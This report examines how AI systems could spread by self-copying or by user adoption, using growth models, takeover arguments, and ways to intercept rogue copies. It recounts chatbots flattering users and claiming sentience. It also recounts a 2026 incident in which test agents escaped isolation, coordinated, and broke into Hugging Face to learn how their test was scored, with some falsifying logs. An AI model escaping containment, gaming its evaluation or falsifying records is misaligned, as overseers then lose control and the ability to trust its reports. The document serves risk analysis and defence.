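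Lopez guessed that there were between about 2,000 and tens of thousands of cases, which is small compared with the 190 million daily users she assumed ChatGPT had. If there were 10,000 cases, that would be one user in 19,000. She found that many of those affected used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness or a brain injury, or were interested in mysticism. But she had no comparison group, and such people may be common among those who post about AI consciousness on Reddit, whether or not they were affected.

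### Why the cases don't give a reproduction number

When a wave of recruitment is over, R equals the share of all cases that began because another person in the group recruited them. In the example with an R of 0.5, a hundred original recruits bring in a hundred more, so half of the final two hundred had a recruiter. Calculating R for the Spiral Personas would require knowing how each case began.

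Lopez could rarely find that out, because few users had published the conversation in which their persona first appeared. In the few transcripts she found, the user had often started with someone else's seed, so some recruitment did take place. But people who start with a published prompt may be more likely to publish the result, so we can't use the transcripts to estimate how common recruitment was.

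The sample also leaves out anyone who kept their persona to themselves. Lopez found her 115 users through their posts, so even if she had counted how many people each one recruited, the average would have been too high.

The timing suggests that many cases began without a recruiter. Lopez found almost none before January 2025, a small number over the next few months, and then a sudden increase at the start of April. Recruitment would normally produce a more gradual rise. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o on 27 March, and she considers that update the most likely cause.

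Few of the recruiters seem to have reached many new people, either. Moderators of ordinary Reddit forums quickly shut down the posts, and users then set up their own forums, where most readers presumably already had a persona. That would have kept R low however convincing the posts were. Similar groups on Discord, Facebook and X may have reached other audiences, though.

### What made the cases so similar

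People who had apparently never met were posting about the same spirals, symbols and demands. One explanation is natural selection. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to Lopez's findings, proposes that what reproduces is a pattern of text and ideas, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. Versions that lead people to post more get copied more. If so, even a sincerely friendly persona might not be safe, because the pattern behind it could spread at the user's expense.

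The essay predicted that distinct varieties would appear by about late 2026. Some would maintain a private relationship for months and do little harm, while others would drive users to frantic posting and then burn out. Features that help the pattern spread, such as campaigning for AI rights, would last longer than spirals and alchemical symbols, which are mostly decoration. According to the essay, if everything still looked as uniform in late 2026 as it had in 2025, that would be evidence against strong selection. No follow-up count appears to have settled the matter by early December.

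Selection requires the pattern to be copied fairly accurately over many rounds, which may not have happened. In Lopez's timeline, the project in which a user published seeds typically came about two months after the persona appeared, which left time for only about two rounds between April and August. *Persona Parasitology* considers rounds of days to weeks, but says that even this may not have allowed many. One commenter on Lopez's essay doubted that the pattern had completed even one round.

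The seeds may also have carried very little information. Another commenter compared them to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in a way they were already prone to. On this view, the model supplies the persona and the seed only triggers it. John David Pressman, who had followed such outputs for years, pointed out that Llama 2, a model from 2023, already wrote about recursion, the void and its own awareness. Language models could therefore produce these themes well before anyone posted a seed.

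*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critique on a personal blog, makes a related objection. Lopez was struck by how many personas used the word "ache" for what seemed to be their lack of memory between conversations, and she thought this might be evidence of real experience. But the models had learned from largely the same text, and by then their users were reading one another's posts, so the personas' agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between strangers who couldn't have copied each other. The critic suggests asking models from before the boom neutral questions about conversations ending, which would take little effort.

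Selection and a shared cause can both operate, but a shared cause explains the sudden start and the dominance of GPT-4o, which selection alone does not.

### Belief, flattery and fashion

The blogger nostalgebraist objected to the word "parasitic" for a different reason. Someone who believed that a sentient being was in serious trouble, and that a Reddit post would help, would naturally post. On this account, the users were altruists who were probably mistaken. nostalgebraist thought Lopez had left out the users' reasons, much as describing Christianity as a text that makes people build churches leaves out why Christians build them. Lopez replied that altruism was only part of the motive, because the personas had also given users an inflated sense of their own importance.

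Chat logs from another group of users give some idea of how that might happen. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines chat histories, some obtained through relatives, from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, 81% of them with GPT-4o. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The model agreed with the human majority 78% of the time.

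The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. They described themselves as sentient, or implied it, in 21.2%. Every participant came to treat the chatbot as a sentient being. "People are really believing the AI," said Jared Moore, the study's first author, in Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'*. (Moore and colleagues also report sycophancy in over 70% of the chatbots' messages, but that category includes simply summarising what the user has said, so it overstates the flattery.)

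Conversations went on more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient than after other messages, and more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues leave open whether the chatbot's claims kept people talking or whether people who were already absorbed both talked longer and encouraged such claims.

The logs, which record private conversations rather than public posts, also support part of Lopez's account. Some participants developed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next, and many worried that it would be erased. The logs contain less evidence of recruiting. Two of the 19 felt they had to share their discoveries with the media, scientists or the authorities, and one tried to found a church. Chat logs would miss some recruiting, since it happens elsewhere. Still, most participants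 seem to have kept their beliefs largely between themselves and the chatbot, even though those beliefs were unusually intense.

The sample can't show how common any of this is. Many participants came from a support group, and others had already appeared in news stories. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so it isn't surprising that all 19 had them.

A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* thought that flattery and engagement could explain the whole episode. Vaguely spiritual language is common in training data, and some people respond to it very enthusiastically. A model trained to win users' approval could learn to produce it without anything having to reproduce. The blog critique calls the result a story that the user and the persona make up together and that flatters them both. This fits the chat logs well. It doesn't explain why users published seeds, but a person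 who believes they have met a new kind of mind would probably want others to meet it too.

Spiral Personas may also have been a fad. Lopez noticed a clear decline in August 2025, which she attributed to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o on 7 August, a decision the company reversed within days after users protested. She thought new cases were still appearing, but more slowly. A movement that sustained itself by recruitment should have been able to survive on other models, using the seeds it had already published. Its rapid decline suggests an R below 1, although publicity about chatbot delusions and boredom among users could have had the same effect.

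Later evidence doesn't settle how many people are still involved. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but the review didn't count recruiters. Pollak (2026), who works on AI-associated delusions, believes a far larger group has had revelatory or spiritual experiences with AI without losing touch with reality. Those people might be better recruiters than anyone in the Stanford sample, because their friends would find them easier to believe if they seem well.

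A chatbot with enough users can also produce many advocates without any of them recruiting others. If one in 19,000 of ChatGPT's current weekly users formed an attachment like the ones Lopez described, there would be about 63,000 such people. At an R of 0.5, they and their recruits would eventually bring in another 63,000.

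## Which route grows faster, alone and together

In laboratory tests, the number of AI copies has doubled within days, and in some cases within an hour, while ChatGPT's user count has doubled about once a year since early 2023. Copying is therefore faster as long as machines are easy to get. The table compares doubling times for both routes.

| Route | Case | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Staged chain of prepared servers | 54 minutes |
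| Copying | Worm on a deliberately vulnerable network | 1.6 days |
| Copying | Rented machines that each earn $800 a day (rent $526) | 9 days |
| Copying | Rented machines that each earn $600 a day | 35 days |
| Copying | Rented machines that each earn $500 a day | never |
| Adoption | Muse, October 2026 | about 20 days |
| Adoption | ChatGPT, January 2023 to September 2026 | about a year |
| Adoption | Average new product, early word of mouth alone | about 22 months |

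The copying figures are much more speculative than the adoption figures, because they come from calculations or from machines that researchers had prepared. Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory of runaway growth in AI populations as a prediction made before anyone has observed such growth. Muse's doubling time won't stay at 20 days. The app was gaining about 250,000 people a day, and at that pace it would take 40 days to go from 10 to 20 million and 80 days to go from 20 to 40 million.

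A short doubling time also matters less if the ceiling is low. Suppose 100 rented machines run 30 agents each and double every 35 days, while a service with ten million users doubles once a year. If both kept growing at these rates, the agents would outnumber the users after about 15 months. But if competition lowers earnings by a dollar a day for every thousand machines added, the population stops growing at 74,000 machines, or 2.2 million agents, and never catches up with the users.

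For some uses, both routes have the same limit, since people want only so many virtual friends and assistants. AIs that replace office workers or take part in simulations may have no such limit, and they make up most of the AIs in Shiller's less likely scenarios with very high numbers.

### What one more copy or one more user adds

Adoption can give an AI much more authority per running copy than making more copies can. A new copy adds computing capacity but no bank account, customers or legal standing. A new user who only asks for recipes also adds little, but one who delegates authority adds more, and an institution can delegate far more than one person can. A hospital that let an assistant schedule its operating theatres might need only a few running copies, but the assistant's tendencies would affect thousands of patients.

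Copies can also gain access without permission, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. They tend to lose that access when the owner notices, whereas a satisfied user may leave an agent connected for years.

Each additional copy probably adds less as the number of copies grows. The ten-thousandth agent working on a mathematics problem, for example, presumably contributes less than the tenth. Shiller thinks cheap computing could lead to large numbers of digital minds that each contribute a little to some big project.

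The better route to influence changes over time. A system with no reputation may add copies faster than it can win trust, but the copies bring it little authority. Once good machines are expensive and another copy adds little, the system has more to gain from users who let it do more.

### How the routes feed each other

Copies can rent chips with users' payments, though serving those users also takes up chips. Extra capacity can bring in more users, as when OpenAI made its Dots available on a cheaper subscription. A human helper can also do things the copies can't, such as passing the identity checks that models failed in the RepliBench tests, opening a bank account and signing a lease. Even if the helper keeps half of the copies' surplus, the copies are better off than if they couldn't rent anything.

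Two equations can describe the early stage, when neither machines nor potential users are running short. C is the number of copies and A is the number of adopters:

dC/dt = gC + mA

dA/dt = bA + aC

On their own, copies multiply at rate *g*, which depends on their earnings, rent and start-up costs. Adoption on its own grows at rate *b*, much as it does through word of mouth in the Bass model while adopters are few. Each copy also wins *a* new users per day, and the money from each user pays to start *m* new copies per day.

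After a while, both numbers grow at the same daily rate, λ. The first equation then becomes (λ − g)C = mA and the second becomes (λ − b)A = aC. Multiplying the two together eliminates C and A:

(λ − g)(λ − b) = am

The larger solution of this quadratic equation is the joint growth rate:

λ = (g + b)/2 + √(((g − b)/2)² + am)

With the invented values g = 0.01, b = 0.02 and am = 0.0002 a day, copying alone grows by 1% a day and doubles in 69 days, while adoption alone grows by 2% a day and doubles in 35. The terms under the root sign, 0.000025 and 0.0002, add up to 0.000225, whose square root is 0.015. The joint rate is 0.015 + 0.015, or 3% a day, so both numbers double every 23 days.

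The feedback has little effect at first. If a is 0.02 and m is 0.01, a system that starts with 100 copies and no users has 149 copies after 30 days, compared with 135 from copying alone. After 200 days it has about 13,500 copies and 27,000 users, while copying alone would have given it about 740 copies.

The joint growth rate depends on a and m only through their product, but their separate values determine the ratio of users to copies. In this example, the system ends up with two users per copy. If each copy instead won two users a day and it took 10,000 users to fund one new copy a day, growth would still be 3% a day, but there would be 200 users per copy.

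| Case | Copying alone | Adoption alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main example | 69 days | 35 days | 23 days |
| Weaker feedback (am = 0.0001) | 69 days | 35 days | 26 days |
| No feedback (a or m is zero) | 69 days | 35 days | 35 days |
| Copies lose money (g = −0.01) | shrinks | 35 days | 27 days |
| Both decline alone (g = b = −0.01) | shrinks | shrinks | 167 days |

If copies win no users, or users fund no copies, long-run growth is no faster than the faster route would be alone. For anyone watching for runaway growth, the most worrying case is when both routes would decline alone, because even with g and b both negative, the system grows whenever am is larger than gb. Someone who tested the copies without users, and the users without extra copies, would conclude both times that the system was dying out.

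### How realistic the example is

The value of b is generous, since adoption grows by only about 0.1% a day at the average product's rate of word of mouth. Using that figure and changing nothing else, the two routes together give a doubling time of 34 days. That is still twice as fast as copying alone, because the copies win users directly, without relying on word of mouth.

The value of am is harder to judge. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and half of that is left after the cost of serving them, or about 33 cents a day. The first week's rent for an eight-chip machine is about $3,680 at the October price, so funding one more machine a day would take about 11,000 subscribers. For am to reach 0.0002, counting machines instead of copies, each machine would have to win about two subscribers a day, or 800 a year. That would be remarkable for an unknown system. A company with a famous product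 could manage it for a while, but probably more because of its brand and existing audience than because of the extra machines.

Users who don't pay make m smaller or negative, because serving them takes machines that could have earned money. About one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users subscribes. Advertisers or investors can make up the difference, but then growth in the number of copies depends on the return they expect.

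### What the two equations leave out

The equations have no upper limits. If the number of users stops rising, their money pays to start the same number of new copies every day, so the number of copies rises in a straight line unless the copies also earn a surplus of their own.

Opposition and rival systems are missing too. If campaigners in the main example persuaded so many people to quit that b fell from 2% to −2%, the two routes together would still produce a doubling every 44 days, because the copies would keep finding new users. Rivals could do more damage. They compete for the same customers, which lowers g, b and a, and they bid up the price of chips, so each user's money pays for fewer new copies.

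The equations also treat g as constant, whatever the size of the population. Crawley and Tanaka argue that cooperation between agents could change this. In their model, the whole population makes a joint attempt to add members. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and success adds κ new members for each existing one. In the same period the population loses a share μ of its members, so it grows only if κp is larger than μ. Since p rises as more agents work together, a small population can shrink while a larger one of identical agents grows.

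In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to break even. Each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%, so it breaks even at about 463 agents. This threshold is extremely sensitive to how much cooperation helps. Halving the parameter for cooperation raises the threshold to about 13,400 agents, and doubling it lowers the threshold to 86. According to Crawley and Tanaka, nobody can say where a real threshold would be, because OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks go up to only 16 agents. They also assume that large and small populations lose the same share of their members. If defenders notice large populations more easily, there may be no threshold at all.

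If there is a population size above which AI copies can sustain themselves, users could matter most at the start. Their money could help a smaller population grow past that size, after which the copies would no longer need it.

### How farming spread into Europe

Archaeologists have a similar problem explaining how farming spread. It reached south-eastern Europe from the Near East about 8,000 years ago and took some 3,000 years to cross the continent. Farmers may have moved into new land and raised children who farmed (demic diffusion), or foragers may have learned farming from their neighbours (cultural diffusion).

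In the early 1970s, Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza estimated that farming had advanced by about one kilometre a year. Fort (2023), in *Neolithic Transitions*, explains how they compared this with a formula for the speed of a population that grows and moves around at random:

v = 2√(Dα)

The growth rate α is about 2.8% a year for pre-industrial farmers settling empty land. D, which measures how far people move, is about 10 square kilometres a year. The formula gives 1.06 kilometres a year, so farmers and their descendants could have produced the observed speed without converting anyone. But Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza thought some conversion had also occurred, according to *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*.

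In *Synthesis between demic and cultural diffusion in the Neolithic transition in Europe*, Fort (2012) combined both processes in one model. He concluded that cultural diffusion, or conversion, explained about 40% of the speed at which farming spread, and the farmers' own growth and migration about 60%. The balance seemed to vary by region. In *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*, Fort (2015) attributed the spread in northern Europe, around the Alps and west of the Black Sea to conversion, but found that migration played a part in the Balkans and central Europe.

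Ancient DNA has since greatly lowered the estimate of how often foragers converted to farming. Each converted forager added local ancestry to the farming population, and this ancestry built up as farming moved further from its origin. Had farmers only replaced foragers, early farmers all over Europe would have had the same ancestry. *The ancient cline of haplogroup K* used the distribution of one genetic lineage to estimate that only about two foragers converted per hundred farmers in each generation. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, fitted simulations to the DNA of 618 people and found that about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year, which made the spread only 0.5% faster.

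In the simulations, realistic rates of conversion hardly changed how fast farming advanced, but they strongly affected the farmers' ancestry. At rates above three conversions a year per thousand farmers, the original farmers' share of ancestry fell below half across most of the map. Similarly, an observer who knows only how fast an AI system is growing would know little about whether the growth comes from copies or converts.

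LaPolice and colleagues measure the effect of conversion as the share of speed that would disappear without it. In the invented AI example, growth without users would fall from 3% a day to 1%, so adoption accounts for 67% of the growth by this measure. Growth without copies would fall to 2%, so copying accounts for 33%. These shares add up to 100% only by chance. With the weaker feedback in the table, they are 62% and 24%, so there is no single correct way to divide the growth between the two routes.

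Some of the farming precedent doesn't apply to AI. Fort calculates that farming would have spread at least 0.68 kilometres a year by migration alone and at most 0.66 by conversion alone. He suggests that conversion was slower because farming is difficult to learn, so foragers learned it only from farmers who lived nearby. People anywhere can learn to use a chatbot in minutes. LaPolice and colleagues assume that farmers lived twenty times more densely than foragers, so there were few foragers to convert, whereas an AI system has billions of potential users.

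Foragers who took up farming also had children who farmed, whereas people who adopt an AI system don't become copies of it and can only pay for copies or help run them. A company could also withdraw an AI system from everyone who uses it, which no company could have done with farming.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

The best-known argument for the power of copying is in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He assumes that around 2036 someone develops an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a human can. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the developer could use the computing power from training to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and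 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then earn money to buy or rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the same chips, until there were billions of copies. Karnofsky argues that such a population could defeat humanity if it coordinated, even if no copy was cleverer than a person. He leaves open why the copies would want to defeat humanity.

In the two equations, this means a huge starting value for C and a high g. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) questions both values. It points out that developers increasingly improve results by letting models compute for longer on each task. If the first human-level systems depend on this, the chips that trained them can run fewer copies at once. The copies may also cost more than the human workers they could replace. In that case, they couldn't earn enough to cover their rent, and g would be negative.

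That might only delay the growth. If the first such copies cost ten times a human wage and the price of a given level of ability kept falling 13-fold a year, they would match the wage after about 11 months. But during that time, people could see the growth coming, and competitors could develop similar systems.

Falling earnings are a more lasting problem, because hundreds of millions of AI copies would compete with each other for work. In Karnofsky's scenario, the developer already has the chips to run the first few hundred million copies, but later growth to billions depends on what the copies earn.

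Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI copies would find ways to stop people from switching off its servers, including by recruiting human allies. These allies could rent servers and buy property for the copies, and the authorities might struggle to notice because a person would officially own everything. He also expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous, because it is profitable, and companies to give them a role in high-level decisions. His argument therefore relies on adoption to fund most of the copies and on allies to protect them.

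Crawley and Tanaka's threshold is a newer argument that the number of agents matters. It would apply to agents well below human level, but their model also assumes that the agents work together effectively. Neither argument gives much reason to worry about many copies that each do what a different customer asks.

### The argument that people will hand over influence voluntarily

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could gain influence because people and institutions find it useful, without a rebellion or a sudden leap in ability. Each decision to adopt it may be sensible for whoever makes it. A firm that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to faster competitors. Investors prefer AI workers partly because firms can replicate them for the cost of computing. In this argument, copying mainly makes adoption more attractive.

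Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, staff and soldiers. If AI does the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes, this dependence weakens, and people may have less influence through strikes, spending or votes. Firms could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would speed up the change.

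Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues believe this has limited how harmful ideas can become, because an idea that harms its followers too much dies out with them. AI systems could spread ideas among themselves. The paper's early example is Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts about Sydney became part of later models' training data, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

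In the two equations, competition would make b rise as more organisations adopt AI, because holding out would put the rest at a greater disadvantage. That could speed up growth when the Bass curve is already slowing. Growth may still be slow, because institutions take years to reorganise their work.

A bigger difficulty is that Kulveit and colleagues show how adoption could transfer a lot of power, but not that any particular system would receive it. They are concerned with people losing influence to AI in general, which could happen even if no single system gained much. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, and any other model would have made the same cuts, the models' own dispositions hardly affect the outcome.

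Sharma and colleagues think people will first have to compete with teams that combine humans and AI assistants. If the assistants distort what these teams value, but the teams still do better than people working alone, influence could shift to the assistants while humans officially remain in charge. Such teams would combine the two routes, since one person could direct a hundred copies and take responsibility for them.

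### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* include only feedback that makes things worse, when people also organise against technology that harms them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly for limits on AI, and activists have gone on hunger strike against its development. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

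In the equations, this kind of resistance would lower b as A rises. Jedlička also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on AI and who defend its expansion. They would raise m by bringing in money and political support. Adoption can therefore create both supporters and opponents of a system, and the equations don't determine which group would be stronger.

Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that pressure in one area undermines resistance in another, for example when firms that profit from replacing workers fund campaigns against protecting those workers. Jedlička fairly objects that they discuss conflict too briefly. But his historical examples are less encouraging than they may seem, since he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to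 stop AI's spread.

The two sides partly disagree about how permanent the loss would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A society that has delegated most of its decisions doesn't meet this definition if it can still take them back.

### If copies stop needing users

Users can fund copies only while the system depends on their money or help. In Lo and Zhao's model, helping people benefits a system after a shared failure, when people choose which systems to restore.

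Suppose such a failure has a 2% chance of happening in each cycle of training and deployment, helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources, and people restore only the copies that helped. Natural selection then favours systems that help 20% of the time, according to Lo and Zhao's formula. That figure falls if the copies can also restore themselves, and reaches zero once their own capacity for recovery is about a fifth of what people provide.

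A growing population can weaken the link even if the copies get no better at maintaining themselves, because people must divide their limited help among more of them. Lo and Zhao also doubt that people will keep rewarding the right systems. Checking which systems were helpful takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) also doubts that mutual benefit would last if AI became much more capable than people. It distinguishes a relationship based on exchange, which would benefit both sides even if the AI didn't care about people, from one that depends on the AI caring about them. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more optimistic. In his simulations, people and AI can settle into a stable relationship that benefits both,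 provided regulation is moderate. Too little regulation can allow AI to dominate, while too much hinders its development and keeps the benefits small.

The results of all three models follow from equations the researchers chose, and none of the models estimates how close real systems are to independence. The dependence is strong at present, since most copies run because a company has customers to serve or investors who expect it to have them.

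## What copying leaves behind and where it can be stopped

A copy that depends on customers, cloud companies and banks also leaves records with them, and each of them can stop dealing with it. The table follows one copy on a rented machine, from the file of weights to its first income.

| Stage | Record | Who holds it | Who can act on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining the weights | Log of who read or transferred the file | The developer, or the site that hosts an open-weight model | The developer, for closed models only |
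| Getting a machine | Account details, contract, network address | The cloud provider | The provider, or a court |
| Paying | Card, bank or cryptocurrency transaction | Bank, card company or exchange | The same companies, and financial investigators |
| Running | Electricity use, chip use, network traffic | The provider or data-centre operator | The provider |
| Earning | Invoices, messages, seller accounts | Customers, sales platforms, tax authorities | Platforms, by closing the account |

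Most of these records look like those of an ordinary small software company. Many legitimate businesses rent eight-chip machines, run a language model on them day and night and sell the output. A provider can see how heavily its chips are used and how much data moves in and out, but it usually doesn't know what the customer's programs are doing. Combining the records can reveal more, for example that the company on the contract has no staff and its owner doesn't exist. But the records are spread across several organisations, often in different countries, that rarely have a reason to compare them.

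### Protecting the weights

A developer can encrypt a model's weights, let only a few people and programs read them, and require a second person to approve any transfer. It can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that store them. If it caps unexplained outgoing traffic at one gigabyte an hour, copying out a one-terabyte model takes about six weeks, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. These limits work only because the weights are such a large file, so they don't protect something as small as a password.

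For an open-weight model, this first intervention point no longer exists. Anyone may download the file, so having it is no sign of wrongdoing. The hosting site may log the download, but the entry looks like all the others. The developer can't recall the file from computers that already hold it or switch off the copies running there. The last chance to intervene at this stage is before the developer publishes the weights, and after that defenders have to find the machines running the copies.

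The US briefly had an export control on model weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, covering certain advanced closed models but not open-weight ones. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

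### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI controlled the machines and kept the logs. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so the incident shows that copies can coordinate, not that they can copy themselves. It also shows how long a developer can take to notice what its copies are doing.

On 8 July, OpenAI began a round of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some of them, mostly those with tasks that turned out to be impossible, found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200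 agents joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how the test was scored. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their task. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

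Most of the dates in the next table come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in a shared software store |
| 26 May | Agents write their first file to an outside website |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI rebuilds the store |
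| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their first command on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert goes off at OpenAI, and staff start stopping the test |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 23 July | OpenAI locks down the research model's weights |

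OpenAI's alert came nearly eight days after the first command on Hugging Face's servers and almost ten weeks after the first message between agents. It flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, where agents were by then breaking into more systems. Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later, and in the meantime agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud account.

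*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs and failed to act on others. The most obvious sign was the outage in early July. OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed the flaws the agents had used and, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), deleted the agents' messages. Agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild. The fixes addressed specific flaws, but OpenAI did not study why its agents were looking for flaws until after the attack.

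Hugging Face was quicker. It used AI to sort its security alerts, and it cut the agents off about two days after their first command. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. But it couldn't tell whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on an outside account. When it contacted Hugging Face again, it learned that two of the credentials had already been replaced because of the attack. It took nine days to match Hugging Face's record of the attack with OpenAI's record of the attackers. When OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged its part, on 21 July, it wrote that its security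 team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had ended the attack on its servers six days before OpenAI's alert.

Hugging Face's investigation also provides an argument for open-weight models. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack material. It then used GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines.

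Because OpenAI owned the systems, it could act on everything at once when it found out. On 20 July its staff disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything that ran on the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. Even so, it found another version from the same family still running on 29 July.

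The logs were incomplete. METR estimates that it saw a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and it found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI reports that no such attempt affected the logs its monitors see. METR's more specific finding seems to contradict this, though all the cases it found were small, obvious tests. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it.

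OpenAI's customers can have a second model review an agent's riskier actions before it carries them out. In preliminary experiments, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI had deliberately left such safeguards off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Other developers have the same reason to test without safeguards, and large tests also run many copies at once. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that, as of September, the incident was still the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI had found from its models.

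### Rented machines

Copies can run on machines rented from many different providers, and nobody has all the logs. The main defence is to check a customer's identity before renting them a machine. In a thorough check, the provider asks for an identity document or company registration, compares it with an official register, screens the name against sanctions lists and asks what the machines are for. The models in the RepliBench tests failed identity checks, but some providers rent out eight-chip machines with hardly any checks. A check also can't stop a person from renting on an AI system's behalf, although the provider then has a person to contact.

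In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. It had not adopted the proposal when the government changed a year later. Two rules from 2026 are narrower and mainly concern China. One, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, sets conditions for licences to sell certain chips there. The recipient has to run "rigorous" identity checks to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

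The other rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s in 95 eight-chip machines. A population that started with one machine and doubled every 35 days would take more than seven months to need that many. The rule also depends on where the customer is headquartered, which has little to do with whether a person is in charge.

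The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. Export licences create a record of who received a large batch of chips and where, which is about as close as governments come to tracking big purchases. A sale to an ordinary buyer inside the US is recorded only by the seller.

Banks keep better records of their customers than cloud providers do, because the law has long required them to identify account holders and report suspicious payments. They can also block a payment or freeze an account. At the October price, renting a hundred machines costs $19 million a year, and a bank would normally want to know who owns a business that spends so much. But software companies routinely pay for cloud computing, so the payments themselves wouldn't look suspicious.

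A provider that becomes suspicious can suspend an account within minutes, which stops every copy on it. Copies with other providers keep running until those providers act too. Platforms where the agents sell their work can sometimes do more, because they can cut off income without knowing where the machines are. A copy with no income has to stop when it can no longer pay for the machines it rents.

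### Whether cutting off paid compute would be easy

AI safety researchers disagree about how hard it would be to stop unauthorised copies from renting or buying computing power. The optimists think it would be difficult to keep copies from making money through crime but fairly easy to keep them from spending it on chips, because only a few companies make the chips and most chips are in data centres with known owners. Copies that do more work also attract more attention, so the population becomes easier to find as it grows.

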